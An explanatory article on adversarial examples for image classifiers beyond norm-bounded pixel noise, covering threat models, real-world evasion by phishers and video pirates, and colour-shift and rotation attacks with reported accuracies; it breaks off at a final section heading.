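# Semantic and video-frame adversarial examples: threat models beyond norm bounds

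## What a norm bound is and which changes it leaves out

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier err. The best-known kind is a photograph with faint computed noise added, so that people still see a cat but the classifier returns "truck". Most research studies only this kind, and allows the attacker only small changes to the pixels, with a fixed limit on their size called a norm bound.

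Semantic adversarial examples are not limited by a norm bound. An attacker changes something people can name, such as the colour of a car, the camera angle, the weather or a hairstyle, and may alter the pixels by any amount as long as people still give the picture its old label. Video-frame adversarial examples usually exceed the bound too, but nobody makes them. They are ordinary video frames that a model gets wrong even though it is right about a similar-looking frame a fraction of a second away.

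How much either kind matters for security depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats these as the rules of a game between attacker and defender. The attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or a specific one, such as the model labeling a cat as a dog (a targeted attack).

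The taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 submissions. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, craft an adversarial example against it, and try that example on the real target. When this works, researchers say that the example transfers. A norm bound specifies the remaining part of the threat model, which is what the attacker may do to the picture.

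### Measuring a change

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels by 32. With one value each for red, green and blue in every pixel, such a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Call the list $x$ and the change $\delta$, so that the altered picture is $x+\delta$. A norm boils $\delta$ down to a single number for its size:

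$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$ this is the L2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As $p$ grows, the largest change makes up more of the total. The limit is the L-infinity norm, which equals the largest change to any single value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which set out these distances for attackers, adds that none of them perfectly measures what people find similar.

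All pictures within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ make up a norm ball, and the standard attack is a search inside it. Let $f$ be the model, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that is high when the model gives the correct label little weight. The attacker wants

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The usual white-box method is projected gradient descent. It starts from a small random change to the image and works out, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value slightly in that direction, brings any that are more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit, and repeats.

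Adversarial training runs the same search during training, so that the model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with the usual ten attack steps, a round of this training takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Their best model classified 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, a record at the time, while the best ordinary models classified nearly all the unattacked images correctly.

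Researchers set the size limit on changes by convention. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Computers store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps on that scale. The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model gets right for every change within the limit. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run strong attacks and report the share of images that the model still gets right. That share can only overstate the true figure, since a better attack might make the model fail on more images.

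The L-infinity norm was adopted on the argument that a digital sensor rounds its readings, so a change smaller than the rounding should not matter. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", which seems fair. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that steer robots, still describes attacks within an L-infinity bound as the field's standard threat model.

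### One pixel of movement

If the left half of a CIFAR-sized picture is black and the right half is white, moving the boundary one pixel to the left turns one column of 32 pixels from black to white. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm of the change is therefore 1, the largest possible, and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8.

If we restore the boundary and instead add noise that changes each of the picture's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, the L-infinity norm of the change is at most 8/255, about 0.031, and the L2 norm is at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, about 1.74.

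| Change to a 32-by-32 colour picture | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Faint noise everywhere | at most 0.031 | at most 1.74 |
| Black-white edge moved by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |

Moving the edge produces a change about 32 times the L-infinity limit and about 20 times the L2 limit, but the picture is still black on the left and white on the right. In a larger picture, 224 pixels a side, a one-pixel shift is harder to spot, but the L2 norm of the change rises to about 26 because the edge is longer. Real photographs are full of edges, and Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting most photographs by one pixel is a large change in any of these norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about a slight rotation.

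A small norm implies a similar picture much more reliably than a similar picture implies a small norm. If no pixel value has changed by more than a few steps out of 255, no dark area has become bright and no strong outline has vanished. An L2 limit gives a similar assurance, since no single value can change by more than the L2 norm of the whole change. Gilmer and colleagues, who strongly criticize norm bounds as a security model, accept that people cannot tell the changed picture from the original if the change is small enough.

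A norm bound must be sufficiently small to ensure that an image's original label still fits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers had been using L-infinity limits as large as 0.4. Within that limit, they tried to alter digits so that people read them as different ones, and succeeded in 37% of attempts with an automated method and 88% of attempts by hand. This is perhaps unsurprising, since 0.4 is two-fifths of the way from black to white. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem at the usual, much smaller limit of 8/255. They showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered to fool their strongest model, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of attacked images. The study was small, and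 CIFAR-10 images are tiny and often hard to make out even before an attack, but the result suggests that the usual limit is slightly too large for CIFAR-10.

Norm bounds are still useful, because failing on invisible noise is a real flaw whatever else a model can do. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. The edge example shows why it is not sufficient. The shifted copy lies outside the ball around the original picture, so a model that classifies everything inside the ball correctly can still misclassify the copy.

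### A definition with a person in it

The obvious remedy is to drop the size limit and require directly what it was meant to secure. An older way of writing the attack was to find the smallest $\delta$ for which the model's answer changes. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a problem in which size does not appear. Write $F$ for the model and $\Omega$ for human vision; then

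$$\text{find } x^* \text{ such that } \Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x) \text{ and } F(x^*)\neq F(x)$$

When the model classifies $x$ correctly, this means that a person gives $x^*$ the same label as $x$ and the model does not.

The requirement that the model classify the original picture correctly is worth keeping, because without it an attacker could leave a misclassified picture unchanged and claim a success. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, requires this. Hosseini and Poovendran remark that an unaltered picture which the model gets wrong is, in a sense, an adversarial example with zero change. Their formula does not quite allow it, because $F(x^*)$ cannot differ from $F(x)$ when $x^*$ and $x$ are the same picture. The remark holds only if the model's label is compared with a person's instead. Whether a paper counts such pictures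 affects its attack success rate, the share of attempted images on which the attack makes the model err.

The drawback of the new definition is that no program can check it. Computing $\|x^*-x\|$ is simple arithmetic that an attack can do thousands of times a second, but a person has to look at the image to evaluate $\Omega(x^*)$.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that agrees with people where L2 and L-infinity do not is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose that, measured from any picture, every picture with the same human label lay closer than every picture with a different label. Then, with only one labelled picture per class, a classifier could give each new picture the label of the nearest labelled one and always match the human label. Such a distance would therefore provide a perfect classifier, which would have no adversarial examples.

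In practice, researchers restrict the kind of change instead. They pass the picture through a function $g(x,\delta)$, where $\delta$ holds the settings of an edit rather than values added to the pixels. For example, $\delta$ might be two numbers, one shifting the hue of the whole picture and the other its colourfulness. Two numbers are easy to search over, and a program can again enforce limits on them. But the designer is now assuming that people still see the same object after $g$ is applied, and this needs to be checked with actual people. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on such attacks skip the check or rely on automated scores that predict human perception poorly.

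### What the person has to agree to

Papers in this area often conflate three possible requirements for an altered image. A change is label-preserving if people still assign the image to the same class, and imperceptible if they do not notice the change. An input is non-suspicious if it passes for a real one, whether or not it resembles any particular original.

Recolouring a red car green in a photograph doesn't change the photograph's label. Anyone comparing the two versions would see the difference, but the green car alone would not look suspicious, since green cars exist. A frog recoloured magenta is also still a frog, but the picture looks doctored even to somebody who never saw the original. A picture can also look natural but no longer fit its original label. Hosseini and Poovendran exclude an earlier method from their definition for this reason, because it used a generative model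 (a network that produces new images) whose output could belong to a different class from the starting picture.

"Imperceptible" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean that people see no difference from the original, or that they see no sign of tampering when they look at the altered picture alone. Fazlija and colleagues use it in the second sense, with a formal test based on human ratings. This sense is close to "non-suspicious", but their test assumes there is an original, whereas a picture generated from scratch has none and can still be non-suspicious. Which condition an attacker must meet depends on who, if anyone, will look at the picture. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of attacker freedom, from changes that nobody can detect to no restriction at all.

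### Frames that nobody edited

Video-frame adversarial examples are found by searching recorded video, so they contain no edit for a viewer to notice. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked a random anchor frame from each of several thousand videos. They collected up to ten frames on either side of it and had people remove any that looked different from the anchor or had the wrong label. A model scores a point for an anchor only if it classifies every remaining frame correctly. If the model classifies the anchor correctly but misclassifies another of these frames, that frame is a video-frame adversarial example.

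This is formally close to the standard attack. Shankar and colleagues point out that replacing the set of approved frames with a norm ball would make their measure the same as ordinary robust accuracy. But the two sets hardly overlap. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) found in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* that neighbouring frames nearly always differ by far more than the usual L-infinity limits. The search is also much shorter, because an anchor frame has only about twenty neighbours, while a norm ball holds too many images for anyone to look at. A person can therefore check every neighbour before any model is run on them.

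## The argument from real attackers: pirated streams, disguises and stop signs

Papers on defending image classifiers against small pixel changes often cite security as their motivation. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty such papers and found that nearly all assumed much the same attacker, who is given a randomly chosen image, may change it within a fixed norm bound, and succeeds if the model errs. Only some of the papers mentioned a real system that such an attacker might target, and almost none discussed one at length.

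Gilmer and colleagues start from the definition of an adversarial example, which sets no limit on the size of the change. Anyone who adds a limit is therefore claiming that something in the attacker's situation enforces it. They looked for such situations, and for each one they asked what the attacker wants, who else will see the input, and whether the attacker can choose the starting picture. If no plausible attacker has to keep changes small, a model that withstands only small changes is not much safer in practice, because an attacker can make a larger one.

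### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit.

| Freedom | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given picture, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirated pay-per-view stream |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that looks real to a person | Disguised face at a guarded entrance |
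| Content-constrained | Anything that carries a certain content | Image spam |
| Unconstrained | Anything | Stolen phone |

A pirate who restreams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers want to see the match for free, so they will put up with cropped edges or a thick border. The pirate must show that match and keep it watchable, but has no reason to hide the editing. Pirates were already cropping videos and re-filming television screens when Gilmer and colleagues wrote. Somebody who posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them is under the same constraint, because the victim must stay recognizable.

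Spammers who send their advertisement as an image have more freedom. They compose the image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original and only has to convey the advertisement. Malware writers have similar freedom, but their program has to run and do its damage, and human perception may not matter.

In the disguise scenario, a group of people banned from a building wants to get any one member past its face-recognition cameras. The guards at the entrance don't know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can use any disguise on any member, as long as the result looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition has even more freedom, because nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything up to the camera.

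Gilmer and colleagues found no example for the first row of the table, where the attacker of a real product or service must make changes that nobody can detect. Attackers often gain from subtlety, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer, but those who cannot manage it may still succeed with a visible change or a different starting picture. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and only five people searched, so a convincing case may still turn up.

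Semantic adversarial examples must keep their original label but may look quite different from the original, so they fit the pirate's situation best.

### A bag over the stop sign

Perhaps the most common example in the papers on small changes was a stop sign altered so slightly that people don't notice, but self-driving cars fail to recognize it. An attacker who wants to cause crashes at a particular junction this way needs expertise in machine learning and has to do a lot of work. The alteration must keep fooling the camera as the distance, angle and light change, and it must transfer to the model in the car, which the attacker probably cannot inspect. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes no such expertise and works against every model at every angle.

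Wind also knocks signs over, and some junctions that should have a stop sign have none. The makers of self-driving cars must therefore design for missing signs anyway, and misreading a sign is less dangerous for a car that can cope with a missing one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that real attackers may have little to gain financially from harming self-driving cars.

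Gilmer and colleagues make the same argument about other stock examples. A driver trying to avoid traffic-camera fines could print a licence plate with a computed pattern that the software misreads. But a misreading only guarantees that a person looks at the photograph, so the driver would do better with fake mud or a spray meant to make the plate unreadable to anybody. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who examines the image will reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery is more attractive. In both cases a person may check the machine's answer, so the attacker is better off with a method that also works against the person.

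Semantic attacks on the stop sign are no more practical than subtle ones. To repaint the sign in a misleading colour or turn it to a misleading angle, the attacker must first find out which colour or angle works and then go to the junction with tools. That is more work than vandalism, and the effect is less certain. The attacker cannot control the weather or the daylight. A car that misreads signs in low sun is dangerous, but this is a reliability problem because the failure happens without an attacker.

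The bag works because the attacker gains when the car detects nothing. Many other attackers need the system to let something through, which vandalism cannot achieve. A pirate who blacked out the boxing match would evade the copyright filter but lose the audience. A spammer cannot delete the advertisement, and a banned visitor who smashes the camera attracts the guards. For such attackers, a semantic change may be the easiest option. Anyone with a video editor can crop or tint a whole match with a few clicks, whereas computing noise against a particular model takes skill and usually some access to the model or a substitute.

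Covering a stolen phone's camera will not unlock it, so the objection from vandalism does not apply here. But the thief has no reason to keep to semantic changes either, because the picture does not have to keep its label for any human viewer.

In one published attack, the attacker wears specially patterned glasses so that a face-recognition system mistakes the wearer for a particular person who is allowed in. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which would fool the guard as well as the system. A mask that good would not make a semantic adversarial example, because people would misidentify the wearer too. The guarded-entrance example supports research on semantic attacks only in its first version, where the guards do not know whom they are looking for and the attacker only has to avoid recognition.

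### The case for keeping the norm bound

Carlini and colleagues accept most of this. They call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited and agree that it does not match real threats perfectly. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the two sides do not disagree much. Their guide defends norm bounds as a research standard, mostly for reasons that do not depend on a realistic attacker.

Carlini and colleagues' first reason for using norm bounds is that they make a claim exact enough to refute. If a researcher claims that a model withstands every change with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, anyone can test this, and a misclassified picture within the limit counts against the claim. They add that a misclassified picture outside the limit may be useful to know about but does not break the defence, because the researcher never claimed that the model would resist it. A claim that a model withstands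 every content-preserving change is harder to settle, because people can disagree about whether a given change preserves the content.

They also want to know how badly a model can fail, with or without an attacker. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case can find failures that random trials miss, and if a strong attacker searches and finds nothing, accidents are unlikely to cause a failure either. Their last reason is to compare models with people. Models match or beat people at some tasks on ordinary inputs but do no better than guessing on slightly altered ones, so robustness measures something that ordinary accuracy does not.

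Norm bounds also have some bearing on security. Let $B(x)$ be the norm ball around a picture $x$, and let $S(x)$ be everything that a real attacker could submit in its place. If the ball lies entirely inside the attacker's set, then

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

since whatever picture does the most damage inside the ball is also available to the attacker. The same holds for errors: a model that misclassifies something in $B(x)$ also misclassifies something in $S(x)$. This is why Carlini and colleagues think that a model which fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

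The inequality depends on the ball lying inside the attacker's set. This is true for a pirate who uploads a file, because the pirate can add faint noise to the file and keep the match watchable. It is not true for a person in disguise, who cannot set each pixel of the camera's picture separately, or when $S(x)$ contains only colour-shifted versions of the picture, because a ball contains many changes that no colour shift produces. In such cases, a failure inside the ball is a bad sign but does not prove that the attack in question would succeed.

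The converse fails even when the ball lies inside the larger set, as with the edge moved by one pixel. The inequality puts no limit on how much worse a model can do outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the strongest defence then known for the MNIST digits. Its developers had trained the model to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and despite many attempts nobody had broken it within that limit.

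Gilmer and colleagues left the digit alone and altered the background. They counted every pixel brighter than 0.7 as foreground, along with all pixels within two steps of such a pixel, and let the attack change the rest freely. The defended model classified none of the altered images correctly. A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the model or its training data, and it took a median of six tries to make the model err.

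A larger norm bound would not have helped, because the pictures with altered backgrounds lay so far from the originals that a ball big enough to contain them would also have contained digits of other classes. Goodfellow had helped to introduce the norm-bounded test as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best defences were essentially trained on the test itself, and the gains did not seem to carry over.

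Some of these defences also made the model worse on unaltered pictures. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack, and many defended models were more vulnerable to it than undefended ones.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, in a subsection under his own name. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them at will and use them against several models. He proposed choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to be present. In a comparison he had published with two other researchers, one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another defended model was never the best choice. A spam filter might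 well face attackers that often, but a camera that reads road signs almost certainly does not.

### What attackers of deployed systems do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. A gradient measures how the model's loss responds to a small change in each input value, and white-box attacks such as projected gradient descent rely on it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

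Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a security company's working detector for phishing pages, which imitate a firm's website to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have known for decades.

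Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, started from 100 phishing pages from a single month that had evaded a commercial detector, and used the 28 that imitated brands in their study. The detector relied on visual similarity, and the phishers had evaded it with changes such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds. People can see and name these changes, so they are much closer to semantic changes than to faint noise. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the phisher needs a non-suspicious input. The page can have any design, as long as the person typing in the password takes it for the real one.

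Yuan and colleagues tested how well such pages fool people by showing screenshots to 470 participants. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw altered ones, in both cases mixed with legitimate pages. Participants recognized 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real phishing pages that had evaded the detector. The evasive pages therefore fooled people about 37% of the time, compared with 49% for the ordinary ones, but an attacker still gains if the detector would otherwise have blocked the page. The comparison is rough because the evasive pages imitated only eight of the fifteen brands in the study. Participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so both kinds of page would probably fool more people in daily life.

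The evasive changes may not have made the phishing pages any less convincing. Yuan and colleagues also made their own altered pages, which got past a detector they had built. People recognized 85% of the pages with added typing errors as phishing. They recognized only 50% to 56%, about the same as for ordinary phishing pages, when the change was a new background image, a row of small pictures at the foot of the page or a password box that showed the password. A background image alters far more pixels than a typing error, so the size of a change was a poor guide to whether it made people suspicious.

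Piracy on YouTube comes closest to the pay-per-view scenario. TechSpot reported that Adalytics, a company that audits online advertising, found more than 9,000 alleged copyright violations there, with over 250 million views in total. Uploaders were cropping films and manipulating the footage to evade YouTube's detection tools, according to The New York Times (2025, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star). India TV adds that some reversed the footage. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported that the picture in pirated college football broadcasts zoomed awkwardly, blurred or changed colour about every five minutes, apparently to avoid detection.

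These edits are an example of content-preserving freedom. The changes of colour and framing are also semantic changes in the full sense, because anyone can see them and the video still shows the same match. This is the best evidence that real attackers use such changes on images, but it has two weaknesses. First, YouTube's Content ID system looks for copies of known works, which is a different task from naming the object in a photograph. Second, although the videos were online, nobody outside YouTube can say whether the edits were the reason, since Content ID may have missed some unedited copies as well.

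Other pirates avoid the filter altogether. AdExchanger's *Pirated Sports Streams Are Warping TV's Most Important Ratings* (2026) describes services that buy a subscription, mirror the broadcast and redistribute it through their own sites and apps. One such stream of the 2026 Super Bowl reached more than 100,000 devices. A pirate with a private site has no upload filter to fool and, like someone who puts a bag over a stop sign, can reach the same goal without attacking the model. Pirates still have a reason to upload edited videos to YouTube, because it brings an audience. The New York Times found that YouTube had recommended pirated videos on users' homepages.

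| Documented evasion | Freedom | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Non-suspicious | Blurred logos, patterned backgrounds |
| Films and sport on YouTube, reported in 2025 | Content-preserving | Cropping, zooming, blurring, changes of colour |
| Super Bowl streams, 2026 | None needed | Used their own sites and met no upload filter |

None of these attackers needed to make an undetectable change, which supports what Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018. It is harder to determine whether real attackers ever compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues say only, "We cannot prove it (yet)", and a carefully computed attack is the kind that victims might never notice or report. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intruders, still cites them for the lack of any concrete case. It adds that an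 outsider cannot access such a system's gradients or test inputs on it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker without gradients who tries random changes, keeps whichever works best and repeats the process from there. This search follows the same plan as one that uses gradients, but it is less efficient because gradients show where in a file a change matters most. Pirates do something similar by hand when they try one crop after another until a video stays up. The random lines that defeated the MNIST defence in about six tries suggest that such a search can be very short.

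How many tries an attacker gets depends on the whole system around the model. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers, not all of which use machine learning. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also responds after a delay, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered the response, or even that a model was involved.

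Researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their own knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues checked the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

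Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence is worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since most real attackers are of that kind. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows everything about it except some easily replaced secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, because a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. This seems right for a claim that a model is robust, because a claim that holds only while attackers are ignorant may fail as soon as one learns more. A company that has to stop pirates who crop and tint their videos has a narrower problem. It can collect the edits they use and train its filter on those, as long as it is prepared to do so again when the edits change.

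## Shifting the colours of an image or rotating it

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested image classifiers on rotated and slightly shifted pictures, and Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tested them on recoloured ones. Both found that classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs misclassify most of them once an attacker has tried enough rotations, shifts or colour changes.

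### Two numbers for a whole picture

Hosseini and Poovendran convert each pixel's amounts of red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. Hue is the pixel's position on a colour wheel that runs from 0 to 1, from red through yellow, green, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is its colourfulness, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the three original amounts and roughly stands for brightness. The attack adds one number, $\delta_H$, to the hue of every pixel and another, $\delta_S$, to every saturation, and leaves value alone:

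$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\text{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V$$

A hue shifted past the end of the colour wheel starts again at red, and "clip" keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. A separate random shift for each pixel would fill the picture with coloured noise. Using the same shift for every pixel keeps the picture smooth, and leaving the value (brightness) unchanged preserves the object's outlines.

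A pixel with red 200, green 50 and blue 50 has a value of 200, a saturation of $(200-50)/200=0.75$ and a hue of 0. Shifting the hue by a third of the colour wheel turns it green. Value and saturation stay the same, so the largest channel is still 200 and the smallest still 50, which makes the new pixel red 50, green 200 and blue 50. Red has fallen by 150 and green has risen by 150, nearly 19 times the usual L-infinity limit of 8. If all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image were this red, the L2 norm of the change would be about 27 with channels scaled to between 0 and 1, against a usual limit of 0.5. A grey pixel would not change, because hue has no effect when saturation is 0.

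Value only approximates brightness. People see green as brighter than red, and the standard greyscale formula gives the red pixel a brightness of about 95 and the green one about 138. The attack therefore slightly changes the pattern of light and dark as well as the colours.

The search for $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$ is random and stops at the first shift that changes the model's prediction, or after 1,000 tries. The first try shifts only the hue. The range of allowed saturation shifts then widens a little with every try, so the search usually finds an error at a small saturation shift if such an error exists. A large saturation shift makes the picture grey or garish, and Hosseini and Poovendran wanted their images to look like ordinary colour photographs. They did not always succeed, and later researchers complained that the false colours were easy to spot.

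| Model (CIFAR-10, 2018) | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Madry and colleagues' model, adversarial training | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

VGG16 is a network design from 2014, so these numbers are dated. A single random change of hue fooled it on more than 14% of images. The model of Madry and colleagues was then the best known defence against small pixel changes, but it did hardly better than the undefended network (the paper gives the model's accuracy as 8.6% in the introduction and 8.4% in the table of results). Training on colour-shifted images helped far more, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by nearly four percentage points. Hosseini and Poovendran doubt that the model trained this way had learned anything general about objects, and expect other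 semantic changes to fool it.

An attacker who can choose only two numbers has little control over which wrong answer the model gives. Targeted attacks on VGG16 succeeded 35.4% of the time on images that the model had classified correctly, or for about three of the nine possible wrong classes per image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, reached the target class only 1.2% of the time. This matters little to a pirate or a banned visitor, who only needs to avoid recognition, but it makes the attack nearly useless for impersonating a particular person.

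### Turning and moving the picture

Engstrom and colleagues gave the attacker three numbers: an angle $\theta$ of up to 30 degrees either way, and a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to about a tenth of the picture's size. That is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Measured from the centre of the picture, the pixel at $(u,v)$ moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}$$

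and black fills the gaps that open at the edges. They searched for a bad setting in several ways. One was to try a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. Another was to follow the gradient for 200 steps, as projected gradient descent does with pixels. They also tried a single random setting, and the worst of ten random settings.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
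|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the picture | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The figures are the share of images that ordinarily trained models still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack did about as well as a single random guess, although it needs full access to the model and the guess needs none. With small pixel changes, by contrast, gradients are the attacker's best tool.

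The shape of the loss explains this. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images, they saw many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST also wide flat areas where the gradient is uninformative. An attack that follows the gradient climbs the nearest peak, which is usually a low one. The loss has many peaks in pixel space too, but earlier experiments had found them to be of similar height, so it hardly matters which one the attack climbs. A grid search avoids the problem by testing settings across the whole range, which is practical only because there are three numbers to set. Trying just two settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture would mean testing $2^{3072}$ images.

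Grid search and random guessing need only the model's predictions, so a black-box attacker can use both. Ten random guesses, very few for a query attack, cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.6% to 20.1%. A defender can run the same search with little computation before releasing a model. But a grid may miss an angle between two of its points that causes an error, and only a mathematical proof covering the whole range can rule that out.

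Rotation caused most of the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the grid search reduced accuracy to 66.2% when it could only shift the image and to 24.7% when it could only rotate it. Hosseini and Poovendran object that rotated images can look unnatural, with black corners and tilted objects. Rotation also pushes part of the image out of the frame, and this lost content might explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in the frame and training new models on images with the same border. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and to 15.4% on ImageNet, which was lower than without the border, so lost content is not the cause. Tilted objects do appear in ordinary photographs because people hold cameras crookedly, though seldom by as much as 30 degrees.

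Adversarial training against small pixel changes helped no more here than it did with colours. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model kept 6.0% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary model. On MNIST it kept only 1.2%, compared with the ordinary model's 26.0%. Learning to ignore faint noise seems to have made the MNIST model more dependent on where the strokes were. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures worked much better on the small images, raising accuracy under the grid search to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy under the search rose by only about 1.5 points, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by ten points.

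Newer models have not fully solved the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted images by one pixel to imitate a slight turn of the camera. They tested models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The shift significantly changed the list for about 40% of test images. A changed list need not lead to a wrong label, so this figure isn't comparable with the accuracies above. They also tested models built to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. When a real camera turns, new scenery enters the image instead, and a realistic one-pixel shift still fooled these models 11% of the time.

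### Recolouring with more care

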